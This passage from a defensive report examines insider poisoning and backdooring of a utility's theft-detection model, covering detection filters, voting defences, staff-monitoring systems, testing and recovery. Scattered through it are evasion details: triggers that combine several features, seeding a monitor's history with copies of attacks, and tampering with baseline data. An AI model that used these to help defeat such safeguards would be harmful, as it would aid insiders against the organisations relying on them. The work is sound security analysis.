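| First month | Revisit one in ten cleared houses | An inspector who clears 20 guilty households has an 88% chance of a revisit to at least one | Up to 1,100 visits a year |
| First three months | Random 5% check of labels from charts | An inspector can no longer count on nobody seeing a label again | 2,500 hours for the full set |
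| First six months | Append-only store; repeat each training run | Nobody can rewrite old data or swap a model unnoticed alone | Storage and one extra run a month |
| First year | Daily passes for meters; staged updates | A technician can open about ten meters a day; the supplier can't update every meter at once | New service tools and slower updates |
| As meters wear out | Signed readings and attestation | Nobody can alter readings in transit or run unapproved software unnoticed | More expensive meters |

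The utility might move the passes forward if its meters have an open diagnostic port, as the meters in Puerto Rico did. It should delay federated learning until most meters support attestation.

### Signs that controls exist only on paper

An auditor can find many empty controls by comparing the written rule with what people and programs actually do. Several signs are easy to check:

- Two inspectors never disagree. With an honest error rate of 1%, a check of 50,000 labels should produce about 500 disagreements. A total of zero suggests that the second inspectors can see the first label and are copying it.
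- Engineers approve long code changes within seconds, or one person controls both the author's account and the reviewer's.
- The system records invalid signatures but accepts the readings anyway. This often begins as a temporary measure during installation.
- Emergency permissions remain active for months.
- An account belonging to a former employee shows a recent login.
- The person who can delete the audit trail is the person whose work it records.
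- Nobody can name the last training run that stopped because of a failed check, and nobody has submitted a deliberately altered record to a test system to see whether it would.

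## Detecting altered data and altered models

Even when access is restricted, an inspector can falsify a label and a technician can falsify a reading, because their jobs require access to this data. The utility can test the training data, the model or both for signs of falsified data before it releases each month's model. Several methods work well in experiments, but each depends on something an insider might control, such as a set of correct records or the computer that runs the test.

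### Testing each source of data

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a filter that uses provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from. The group applied it to connected devices in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018). The filter is the only defence against poisoned training data that Aloraini and colleagues list in their survey of insider attacks.

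In the 2018 paper's version of the polluting-factory example, the regulator trains a model on air-quality measurements and readings from sensors around factories. The regulator uses the model to identify which chemicals make the air worse and to regulate emissions. The managers of a polluting factory want to hide the effect of one chemical, so they release it right beside the sensors on days when they expect the air to be very good. The training data then links high levels of the chemical with clean air.

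The sensors work correctly throughout and sign every reading, so a signature check finds nothing wrong. However, the signatures also tie the misleading readings to that factory. The filter uses this link to test all the data from one source together:

1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as a factory or a device.
2. Train one model on all the records and another on all but one group.
3. Test both models on a separate set of trusted records.
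4. If the model trained without the group is clearly more accurate, discard the group.
5. Repeat for every other group.

An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, tested records individually. Testing groups of records makes the damage easier to see and requires far less computation. The utility would need about ten extra training runs to test its inspectors, compared with a million to test every record. When there are so many sources that removing one hardly changes the model, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the suspect group, and averaging several trials.

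An honest group can also reduce accuracy by chance, so the 2018 version measures how much adding or removing a group of trusted training records changes accuracy. In the experiments, the researchers discarded a group if its effect exceeded the average by more than one standard deviation. If the chance effects followed a normal distribution, this threshold would wrongly discard about 16% of honest groups, or the records of one or two of the utility's ten inspectors every month. A higher threshold would discard fewer honest groups but miss more poisoned data.

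### How well the filter works

The experiments used simulated devices, artificial data and images of handwritten digits rather than data from real factories. In one test, ten devices supplied 1,000 correct records and two others supplied 200 poisoned records. The 2018 filter needed at least 100 trusted records to improve the model. With 380 trusted records, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on the correct data.

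The 2017 results, from the version without the chance adjustment, varied more:

| Records per device | Dishonest devices | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy with only correct data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70 | 70% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

In the second row, the filter made the poisoned model slightly less accurate than with no defence, probably because it discarded honest devices. The filter was most useful when the unfiltered model was no better than guessing.

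The utility might have no trusted records. For this case, another version of the method sets aside part of each source's data for testing and tests each source only on records from the other sources. Otherwise, a dishonest device could supply false test records that agree with its false training records. This version improved the model only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

Two sources of false data can also make each other harder to detect. In a simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, the correct answer was usually "no" below zero and "yes" above it. Device A added false "no" records at 5, which helped move the model's boundary to 4.54. Device B added false "no" records at 2.5. When the researchers removed A's data, the boundary moved back towards zero, so the model classified B's false "no" records in the test data as "yes". Its measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which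 made A's data look genuine.

The filter could still catch B. The researchers therefore recommend retesting the sources that passed whenever the filter finds a dishonest one. In the worst case, this raises the number of tests from *k* to *k*², or from 50 to 2,500 for the utility's technicians.

### Why the filter misses backdoors

The filter works only if poison makes the model less accurate. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and trusted records are unlikely to contain it. The models trained with and without the poisoned group would then do equally well in the test.

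The bribed inspector's 100 false labels are nearly as hard to find. If they caused errors on 100 records in a million, a trusted set would need 10,000 records to reveal one extra mistake on average. Discarding the inspector's whole group might also make the model worse, because it would remove about 2,000 thefts, most of them correctly labelled. In the 2017 experiments, dishonest devices sent only poisoned data, which made them much easier to catch than an inspector who lies about one label in a thousand.

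Discarding a group could even help the attacker. If only one factory emits a certain chemical and the filter discards that factory's data, the model can't learn what the chemical does. That would be the result the factory's managers wanted when they altered the data.

The results also depend on how the records are grouped. Grouping by inspector can reveal false labels, but a technician's false readings may be spread across all ten inspectors' records, so the utility would need to repeat the test with records grouped by technician. Anyone who can edit the provenance records can defeat both tests by attributing false labels or readings to someone else. A shared login has a similar effect because it merges several people into one source.

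Some of the same researchers developed a separate method for detecting backdoors, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It groups training records by the activity they produce inside the network. A model may label one record "honest" because it shows normal consumption and another because it contains a trigger, and the two kinds of record can form separate clusters.

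### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Spelter and colleagues, who planted backdoors with as few as ten poisoned network flows in a million, also developed a way to find the feature that an attacker used as the trigger. For each feature, a program takes flows from real attacks and searches for the smallest change to that feature that makes the model classify most of them, for example 80%, as harmless. The program can add an amount to the feature, replace it with a fixed value or copy values from harmless flows.

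This search is unreliable by itself, because a clean model can also be very sensitive to some features. In one test, the researchers poisoned the rate of return packets (those sent back to the computer that opened the connection), but the search ranked that feature only 21st.

They therefore train a baseline model with the same architecture on a small set of data that they assume is clean. They use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's behaviour. The baseline should learn the normal behaviour without the backdoor, since its data doesn't contain the trigger. They then repeat the search on the baseline and calculate two differences for each feature:

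structural drift = |*δ*(suspect) − *δ*(baseline)|

behavioural drift = |*s*(suspect) − *s*(baseline)|

Here *δ* is the smallest change that fools the model, and *s* is the highest success rate from any of the three kinds of change. Dividing each drift by its largest value among all the features gives two numbers between 0 and 1, *D* and *B*. The feature's score is

(*D* + *B* + √(*D*² + *B*²)) / 3

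The following table shows the highest-scoring features in two tests.

| Poisoned feature | Highest-scoring features | Structural drift | Behavioural drift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the flow | Duration of the flow | 5.80 | 0.163 | 1.070 |
| | Shortest active period | 0 | 0.185 | 0.667 |
| Total time between return packets | Rate of return packets | 3.38 | 0.099 | 0.914 |
| | Total time between return packets | 3.24 | 0.099 | 0.889 |
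| | Longest time between return packets | 0 | 0.169 | 0.667 |

The poisoned feature stood out clearly in the first test but came just behind an unpoisoned feature in the second. These two features are closely related, because longer gaps between packets usually mean fewer packets per second. A defender should therefore investigate several high-scoring features, since deleting records based only on the top one could leave the poison in place.

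Spelter and colleagues say that the poisoned feature always scored well above the others, but their second test contradicts this. The score also can't show whether a model has a backdoor, because whichever feature has the largest drift of either kind scores at least 0.667, even if both models are clean and the differences are tiny. The published rankings cover only poisoned models, so they don't show how high a clean model's scores would be.

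### Repairing the model

Once the utility knows the trigger, it can delete or correct the records that contain it and train a new model. If it doesn't have the original data, for instance because a contractor trained the model, it can try to repair the existing model. Spelter and colleagues compared the activity of each neuron on inputs with and without the trigger. They disabled the neurons most involved in the backdoor, one after another, until the backdoor largely stopped working. They then trained the model briefly on new, clean data to restore its accuracy.

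| Share of training data poisoned | Attacks that got through before the repair | Attacks that got through after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

The repair nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. In the other case, about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. That case had the lowest level of poisoning at which the backdoor had worked every time, but the researchers don't explain why it was harder to repair. The utility would have to test each repaired model with the trigger before using it.

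An insider could evade the search by using a trigger that combines several features, because the program changes only one feature at a time. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers can weaken the signal from each feature, and their own two-feature backdoors were especially effective. They tested the method on one dataset and one type of neural network. For suitable types of model, an engineer could also use one of the backdoors that no efficient test can find.

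### Filtering records before training

A defender can also stop suspicious records from reaching the training set. Dolejš and colleagues did this for a malware detector that learns from newly collected files. They trained three models on data reserved for this purpose. One examined the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text and software libraries, and the third its structure. A new file entered the training set only if all three models agreed about it.

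The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily modified malicious files. The structural model caught 94.2% by itself, compared with 25.0% for the byte model and 18.4% for the content model, so using all three provided little more protection than using the structural model alone.

That test also left out the most harmful files, which were the most lightly modified. When poisoned files entered the training set with false labels, the most lightly modified ones reduced the share of malware that the detector caught by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the heavily modified ones. The researchers report that the structural model could usually detect the light changes too, but the 95.6% figure does not cover them.

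The filter kept only 84.5% of legitimate files. At that rate, the utility would lose 155,000 of its 1,000,000 records, including about 3,100 thefts if the filter rejected thefts and normal records equally often. It might lose a larger share of thefts, because the models have seen fewer examples of them. Staff could review the rejected records instead of discarding them, but at three minutes each this would take 7,750 hours.

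For the utility, such a filter would work best against false labels. If an inspector recorded an obvious theft as honest use, the models' predictions would probably contradict the label. A technician who alters readings could cause all three models to give wrong results if they used only those readings. At least one model should use data the technician can't change, such as readings from a transformer meter that another team maintains.

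### Who controls the clean records?

Most of these methods need records that the defender knows are correct. The provenance filter works best with a trusted test set, the method from Spelter and colleagues needs a clean baseline, and Dolejš and colleagues reserve data to train their filter. An insider who can change those records can hide an attack or make an honest colleague look guilty.

Suppose a backdoor depends on ten of the utility's million records. If the engineers chose 10,000 records at random for a baseline, there would be a 90% chance that they included none of the ten. But a dishonest engineer who chose the records could include all ten, which would make up 0.1% of the baseline's data, a hundred times their share of the full training set. Both models could then learn the backdoor, and the comparison would show little or no drift.

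Random selection isn't enough if many labels are false. A bribed inspector would supply about a tenth of the labels in a random sample, and undetected meter fraud would appear in it as honest consumption. The utility therefore has to recheck the sample, preferably with people who didn't produce the original labels.

For example, an auditor could choose 1,000 households at random and send two inspectors to each on different days. The 2,000 visits would occupy all ten inspectors on the team for 40 working days. If 2% of households steal, the sample would contain only about 20 thieves, so each one would change the measured detection rate by five percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to reveal a badly damaged model but not a few protected customers.

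Inspecting households that the current model has flagged would find more thieves for the same number of visits. However, a backdoored model doesn't flag the customers the backdoor is meant to protect, so they would be missing from the sample. The utility could inspect both a random sample and flagged households, and an auditor should calculate accuracy separately for each group.

The auditor should also hide the sample from the engineers, because someone who knows the test records can make a model do well on them. The utility will have to replace part of the sample regularly as customers' habits and methods of theft change. Even then, two honest inspectors may both miss a well-hidden device, as the Italian inspectors in Malta initially did.

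### Giving each inspector one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that limits the effect of poisoned data without having to find it. The defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents, so changing one record can't move any others.

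Adding or removing one record affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, changing *r* votes can reduce the gap between them by at most 2*r*. The winner is safe if

2*r* < *a* − *b*

This guarantee, called a certificate, holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the records. It means that the poisoned records can't have changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

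The utility could train a separate model on each of the ten inspectors' records and have the models vote. One dishonest inspector could then change only one vote, whether they falsified ten labels or all 100,000. Suppose the models vote 7 to 3 that a household is stealing. One dishonest inspector could change the vote to 6 to 4, and the household would still be classified as stealing. Two could produce a 5 to 5 tie, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. If the utility inspected every tied household, two dishonest inspectors couldn't hide this thief, but they could cause a visit to an honest household with a 7 to 3 vote in its favour.

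The disadvantage is that each model learns from only 100,000 records, including about 2,000 thefts. Experiments by Levine and Feizi show how much accuracy this kind of division can cost:

| Data | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Images an attacker could add or remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
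| | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer. Using more parts helped with handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise from a few examples. With photographs and traffic signs, it made the individual models so inaccurate that the guarantee also got weaker.

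If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely train on all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 250 parts, this version was 90.3% accurate on the photographs and could tolerate 124 false labels. It suits the utility's case because the inspectors can't alter readings. All ten models could learn common consumption patterns from the full million records, while each learned to recognize theft from one inspector's labels.

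If a utility grouped records only by inspector, neither version would protect it against a technician. The readings from a technician's 4,000 meters could appear in all ten parts and influence every vote. The utility could instead create a part for each combination of inspector and technician, 500 in all. If the records were evenly spread, a technician would then control ten votes and an inspector 50. But each model would have only 2,000 records, including about 40 thefts, which may be too few.

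The utility should assign households to inspectors at random. If one inspector covered only farms and another only apartment buildings, their models would often disagree even if both inspectors were honest. The utility should also send flagged households to a random inspector, because voting doesn't prevent a bribed inspector from clearing a house in person. Voting also doesn't protect against an engineer who can change all ten models or the program that counts the votes.

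### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compared their approach to washing hands, which removes unseen germs. In their example, which resembles the bank's loan model, a tax authority buys a fraud-detection model from a supplier that also sells tax evaders the changes to their forms that fool it. If the authority can't find the backdoor, it can avoid running a suspicious form through the model directly and work out the answer from the model's outputs on other inputs.

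Suppose the correct theft score equals 10 plus the percentage fall in a household's consumption. The model follows this rule, except that a backdoor gives a score of 0 to a household whose consumption fell by 73%. The utility queries the model with falls of 20% and 50% and gets scores of 30 and 60. A straight line through these two points gives the correct score of 83 for the suspicious household.

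One of the other questions might also get a false answer, so the method chooses the points it asks about at random, repeats the calculation several times and takes the median. Asking about very similar households would be less safe, because an attacker could corrupt all the answers near the protected one.

This version requires the correct answers to roughly follow a straight line, or its equivalent with many features. The method also magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 61 instead of 60, the calculated score would have been 84.8, which is off by 1.8. In the basic proof, a model with 50 features would have to be accurate to within 0.01 points on most inputs to guarantee a result within 10 points. Goldwasser and colleagues reduced this problem with a version that also uses correct samples. They proved similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow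 decision trees.

The proofs assume that the attacker controls the model but not the correct answers or the distribution of inputs. They also require inputs to be spread evenly over a known range, and household electricity use is not. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

The defender also has to confirm that the model is accurate on most inputs, and an inspector could mislead the defender by supplying false labels for that check. An engineer who controlled the program that queries the model could make that program return a different answer.

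A utility with a million labelled records and a monthly training run can train its own model if it distrusts a contractor's, which is simpler than removing a backdoor without finding it. Such removal would be more valuable to an organisation that can't afford to train a replacement.

### Ordinary causes of suspicious results

Many innocent events look like poisoning. Electricity use falls in spring when customers turn off their heating, and new solar panels reduce the power a household takes from the grid. A faulty batch of meters can under-report just as rigged ones do. A new inspector may recognise thefts that a predecessor missed, which changes the labels.

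*Online AutoML* tested programs that raise an alarm when the pattern of a model's errors changes. With one type of decision tree, the most sensitive of these programs raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the labels were false. No alarm in any of the label-flipping tests coincided with an altered record. With so many false labels, some alarms should have coincided with them by chance, so the study's method of matching alarms to altered records may be unreliable. Still, the 13 alarms on clean data show that an alarm is not proof of an attack.

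The utility can rule out some innocent causes by comparing groups of meters. A change of season should affect most households at once, so the utility should compare each month with the same month a year earlier. A manufacturing fault should affect one batch of meters across several technicians' areas. A change that affects only one technician's meters is more suspicious, although a local power cut or factory closure could also explain it.

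If the utility catches some of the customers who used a backdoor, their records can help it find others. Kaneko notes that investigations after an incident can supply the examples a defender needs to reconstruct a trigger planted through labels.

| Access to guard against | Method to try | What could defeat it | Innocent cause of a similar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector who falsifies many labels | Provenance filter, grouped by inspector | Another inspector who supplies false test records | An unusual district or a new inspector |
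| An inspector who falsifies a few labels | One vote per inspector | A second dishonest inspector, or a close vote | Models that disagree because they have too little data |
| A technician who alters many readings | Provenance filter, grouped by technician | False provenance records | A faulty batch of meters or local weather |
| An inspector and customers who plant a backdoor together | Comparison with a trusted model | A trigger with several features, or poison in the baseline's data | Baseline data from a different season |
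| A customer or outside supplier who submits false data | Filter before training | Small changes, or control of all the data that the filter examines | Solar panels or new appliances |
| A contractor who supplies a finished model | Train a replacement | Poison in the utility's own training data | Different training data or settings |
| An engineer who alters the model or training code | Independent repeat of the training run | A second dishonest engineer, or malicious code that both runs use | Rounding differences between computers |

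## Watching for misuse, testing the defences and recovering

Checks on data and models can show the utility that something is wrong with a month's training set. To find out who changed it, the utility also needs records of what people and programs did.

### Logs for a learning system

Most companies already record logins, emails and file downloads. These records are little help in detecting poisoning, because an inspector who falsifies a label can log in at the usual time and download nothing. The utility needs to log the steps that turn a reading into a released model.

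| Log | What each entry should record | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Label edits | Inspector, household, old and new label, time of the visit | A label changed from "theft" to "honest" weeks after the visit |
| Dataset versions | Hash of the data, records added or removed, account used | Records that disappear between two versions |
| Training jobs | Versions of the code and data, random starting value, running time | A run that takes much longer than last month's |
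| Model releases | Hash of the model, author, approvers | A model with no matching training job |
| Meter maintenance sessions | Technician, meter, work order, settings before and after | A changed setting that the work order doesn't explain |

The logs are more useful together than separately. A household's recorded consumption may fall in the week after a maintenance session because the family is on holiday, but if consumption falls after each of 30 sessions by the same technician, the utility should open some of those meters.

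### How software learns what is normal

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a technician opens a meter without a work order. A learned monitor estimates what each person normally does and scores how far their activity departs from it. Examples of real attacks are scarce, so researchers often train such models on normal activity alone, as in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

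Google has used a learned monitor since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain that one neural network turns facts about an employee, such as their team, meetings and code reviews, into a list of numbers *c*. Another turns facts about a document or database, mainly who has used it recently, into a list *a*. Both lists have length 1 when treated as vectors, and the score for an access is

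score = 1 − *c* · *a*

The score is near 0 when the employee resembles the usual users and near 1 when they don't. To train the networks without examples of attacks, the researchers randomly paired employees with things other people had opened, and treated these pairs as suspicious. The monitor also ignores an unusual access if several similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a business reason.

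To test the monitor, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, under supervision. In a company of more than 100,000 employees, the monitor would have led analysts making ten investigations a day to three or four of the 15. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they investigated, so the real number might be lower.

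This is a good result for detecting people who snoop outside their own area, but a bribed inspector can misuse access without doing so. The researchers acknowledge that their monitor can't detect misuse that looks like everyday work. It also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers for it to compare.

Language models can read many kinds of log at once. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten of them on 51 days of simulated office records. Only 106 of the 2,904 records came from the three insiders. Some models reached equally accurate final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms on normal activity. When an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then used their account, the weaker models detected the attack but blamed the employee. Three insiders are too few to establish which model is best, but the results show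 why an alert about an account shouldn't count as proof against its owner.

### Misleading the monitor

A learned monitor has the same general weaknesses as the theft model. An insider may be able to influence the history the monitor learns from, or make a harmful action look ordinary.

Kantchelian and colleagues measured the first weakness by copying the volunteers' attacks into the training history as normal activity. With up to four copies, the monitor still ranked some attacks among the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events. With 256 copies, it did worse than random selection. An insider who was already misusing their access when the utility installed a monitor could have a similar effect without intending to.

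Fixed rules don't have this problem because they don't learn from past behaviour. The utility should therefore keep a rule that every maintenance session needs a work order, even if technicians have ignored it for years.

### The CERT dataset

Few researchers can test a monitor inside a company like Google. Most use artificial logs known as the CERT dataset, named after the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (2013) describes how Glasser and Lindauer made the dataset by simulating 500 days of logins, emails, web browsing and file use in a large organisation, then adding a few attacks designed with counter-intelligence experts. Anyone can share these logs without exposing employees' private behaviour, and can check a detector's results because the attacks are already known.

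The dataset has several versions, and the choice of version matters:

| Version | Simulated employees | Malicious insiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.125% |

Version 4.2 of the CERT dataset contains an "unrealistically high amount" of planted attack data, according to its documentation, *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*. Yet nearly half of the 131 studies that Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed in *The Cert Dataset Decade* used this version, while fewer than a quarter used version 6.2. They concluded that the easier version 4.2 had inflated the published results.

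Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for the theft model. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version 4.2 of CERT contains 32.8 million activities, of which 7,316 are abnormal, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.98% accurate. A low false-alarm rate can be just as misleading. One method in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) raised only 0.42 false alarms a day on version 4.2 but identified almost none of the insiders. That paper wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data.

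Other simulated data can be harder for detectors. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the staff of three small organisations, some of whom carried out attacks. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT. Even the lower score may be too optimistic for a real company, because these employees were simulated too.

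CERT's designers acknowledged that their simulated data can test whether a program finds the employees who use USB drives most often, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious. The simulation contains only the designers' ideas about how malicious people behave.

For a utility, a more basic limitation is that none of the five attack scenarios in version 6.2 involves a training label, a released model or a meter. In four of them, an employee takes files or data. In the fifth, a system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email.

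Research on connected devices fills little of this gap. Nurse and colleagues knew of no insider detection system that used data from such devices. Later, *A Novel Insider Attack and Machine Learning Based Detection* (2021) reported accurate detection of a device that abused message routing in a simulated network, but a technician can change a meter's settings without disturbing the routing. The utility also can't simply copy another company's detector. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that a detector trained on one company's staff rarely works unchanged at another, because roles and normal behaviour differ.

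### How many alerts would be real?

The utility's ten inspectors, 50 technicians and four engineers make 64 people to monitor. Suppose that:

- one malicious insider appears per 500 person-years, meaning one a year among 500 employees
- the monitor raises a false alert about 1% of people each month
- it has an 80% chance of catching a real insider within the year.

All three figures are assumptions. They give the following results for a year:

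false alerts = 64 × 12 × 0.01 = 7.68

insiders caught = (64 ÷ 500) × 0.80 = 0.102

chance that an alert is real = 0.102 ÷ (0.102 + 7.68) = 1.3%

The utility would therefore investigate about 75 false alerts for every real one, and would see a real one about once every ten years. Catching every insider would raise the chance that an alert is real to only 1.6%. Cutting false alerts to a tenth would raise it to about 12%, so the utility would gain much more from reducing false alerts than from improving detection.

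Monitoring fewer people doesn't change the 1.3%, because false and real alerts fall in proportion, but it does make the work manageable. If each investigation took two days, monitoring the 64 people would require about 15 days of investigation a year. Monitoring a workforce of 2,000 would produce 240 false alerts and require 480 days, and busy analysts might start to close alerts without reading them.

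A small group with defined powers also has more predictable work. An inspector should edit labels only on assigned records, and a technician should open only the meters on the day's work orders. The utility can check these limits exactly, but normal behaviour would be much harder to define for an office manager who deals with every department.

### Combining two warnings

An alert about a person is more convincing if a separate check finds something wrong with their data. Suppose the data check flags 60% of guilty people and 5% of innocent ones. A flag from it strengthens the alert less if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes.

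| Evidence | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | 7.68 | 0.102 | 1.3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.38 | 0.061 | 14% |
| Both, when half of the false behaviour alerts also have a data anomaly | 3.84 | 0.061 | 1.6% |

The situation in the last row could easily happen. A new inspector who takes over a farming district may work unusual hours and also record an unusual number of thefts. The second warning then adds almost no evidence of misuse, because the new district explains both. Both checks can also miss the same attack, for instance if an engineer can edit the activity logs and the training data.

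Requiring both warnings would also reduce the chance of catching a real insider from 80% to 48%, even if the two checks were independent. One of the three insiders in Flynt's simulation was a careless employee who left a password in some code. This produced only one kind of signal, so a rule requiring two would have missed them. The utility should use the second warning to decide which alerts to investigate first, not to dismiss the others.

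### Objections to monitoring staff

Monitoring matters because some misuse leaves no other trace. Ring, for example, had to rely on reports from colleagues to learn that employees were spying on customers. Logs can also protect honest staff. If a batch of meters fails, the maintenance log can show that the technician never changed the settings.

The most common objection to monitoring is privacy. Insider research often relies on information that has little to do with the job. The CERT data includes simulated personality profiles, and the records that Flynt created include changes in the tone of employees' messages. Even a maintenance log shows where a technician was all day. Anyone who can read these logs could also misuse them, so the utility should log their searches too.

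Labour law may limit how employers monitor staff. In the European Union, data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and employers generally have to tell staff about it. In Germany, an employer with a works council, a body elected by staff, needs its agreement before introducing technology to monitor behaviour or performance. The EU's AI Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. The utility's staff-monitoring system could therefore face stricter rules than its theft model.

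Monitoring can also damage trust. The ACFE's study found that employees' tips expose many workplace frauds, and people who feel that their employer treats them as suspects may be less willing to report a colleague. At a 1.3% chance of guilt, most of the people the utility questions will be innocent, and a few clumsy interviews could do lasting harm.

The strongest objections are to reading messages and scoring moods, and the utility doesn't need to do either. It can log changes to labels, data, code, models and meters, tell staff what it records, and have someone outside their team review the alerts. Deleting the logs early would better protect privacy, but a typical workplace fraud lasts a year, so the utility should keep them for longer than that.

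### Testing with harmless changes

At the assumed rate, the 64 people would include a new malicious insider about once every eight years. To find out how many attacks it might miss without waiting for real ones, the utility can have authorised testers make known, harmless changes and count how many the staff and software find.

A manager should approve each test in writing. The testers should use an isolated copy of the data, code and logs, because a false label in the live data could end up in the next model or send an inspector to an innocent household. They should record every change in a list that the people running the checks can't see. They should also choose the changes themselves, because the designers of a check tend to think of the attacks it was built to catch. Google's volunteers chose their own methods for a similar reason.

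Suppose the utility's checks catch all 30 test changes. They might still miss nearly one such change in ten. If the true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all *n* changes is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

| Changes made, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
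| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The result applies only to the kinds of change that the testers made, so it doesn't cover a kind of backdoor that nobody tried. If the 30 changes consisted of six each of false labels, altered readings, code edits, swapped models and deleted log entries, the miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 39%.

An isolated copy can't show how people would respond to a real alert. The utility should rehearse the response separately, for example by checking whether the staff on duty on a Friday evening know who can stop a release.

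### The order of recovery

Once the utility has real evidence of tampering, it should act in an order that stops the damage without destroying what investigators need.

1. Freeze releases. The utility stops the monthly training run and any automatic action based on the model's scores.
2. Revoke access. It closes the suspect's accounts and replaces any keys they could have copied, including those of programs they maintain. This should be a precaution and not a punishment, because the suspect may be innocent.
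3. Preserve evidence. Someone outside the suspect's team copies the logs, data, code and models and records their hashes. Suspicious meters stay as they are until an investigator has examined them.
4. Return to an earlier model that the suspect could not have affected.
5. Trace the affected records.
6. Retrain without them, and test the new model before ending the freeze.

Choosing which earlier model to restore can be difficult. Suppose a revisit in June shows that an inspector falsely cleared a house the previous September. Every model since October is suspect, and the inspector may have entered other false labels before September. The utility should therefore keep at least two years of models and the exact data used to train each one. An old model may also work poorly on houses with new solar panels or miss new methods of theft. If no trustworthy version is recent enough, the utility can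 choose houses to inspect at random until it has retrained the model.

### Tracing poison to its source

A utility that knows who the suspect is can use its provenance records to list every label or reading that person could have changed. If it knows only that the model missed a particular thief, it has to work backwards from that mistake to the data that may have caused it.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed a method for tracing a neural network's mistake to the training records that caused it. The method groups the records by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximates what the model would do without each group. If the mistake would remain without a group, the method rules that group out. It repeats this until only the records responsible are left.

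In tests on images and malware, Shan and colleagues' method for identifying poisoned training records found more than 96.8% of them, and more than 98.4% of the records it identified were poisoned. It also recognised when a mistake wasn't caused by poisoning, such as an ordinary error or an evasion attack. But the researchers assumed that the attacker could change only training data, so their results don't cover an engineer who edits the code or the finished model.

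Finding a poisoned record doesn't identify who poisoned it. The utility also needs provenance records that the suspect can't alter. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a mistake that the method would trace to an innocent supplier of data, and they want a person to confirm the findings before anyone acts on them.

In federated learning, the server never sees the training records, so an investigator has to trace the devices instead. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) proposed what they describe as the first method to do this starting from a misclassified input. Such methods typically need information about the updates from training, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026). A utility that discards the updates after each round may be unable to use these methods later.

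### Retraining or unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records, without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that it often doesn't remove the effects of poisoned records. They tested eight methods, using a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poison.

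In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced a model's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining raised it to 89.2%. Two unlearning methods left the model no better than guessing, while the best one, which continued training on the clean images, reached 86.7%. But this method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images, which are closer to what a bribed inspector would want. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data moves a model's parameters further than ordinary data does, and in a direction that more training on clean data doesn't reverse. Their experiments with simpler models support this explanation.

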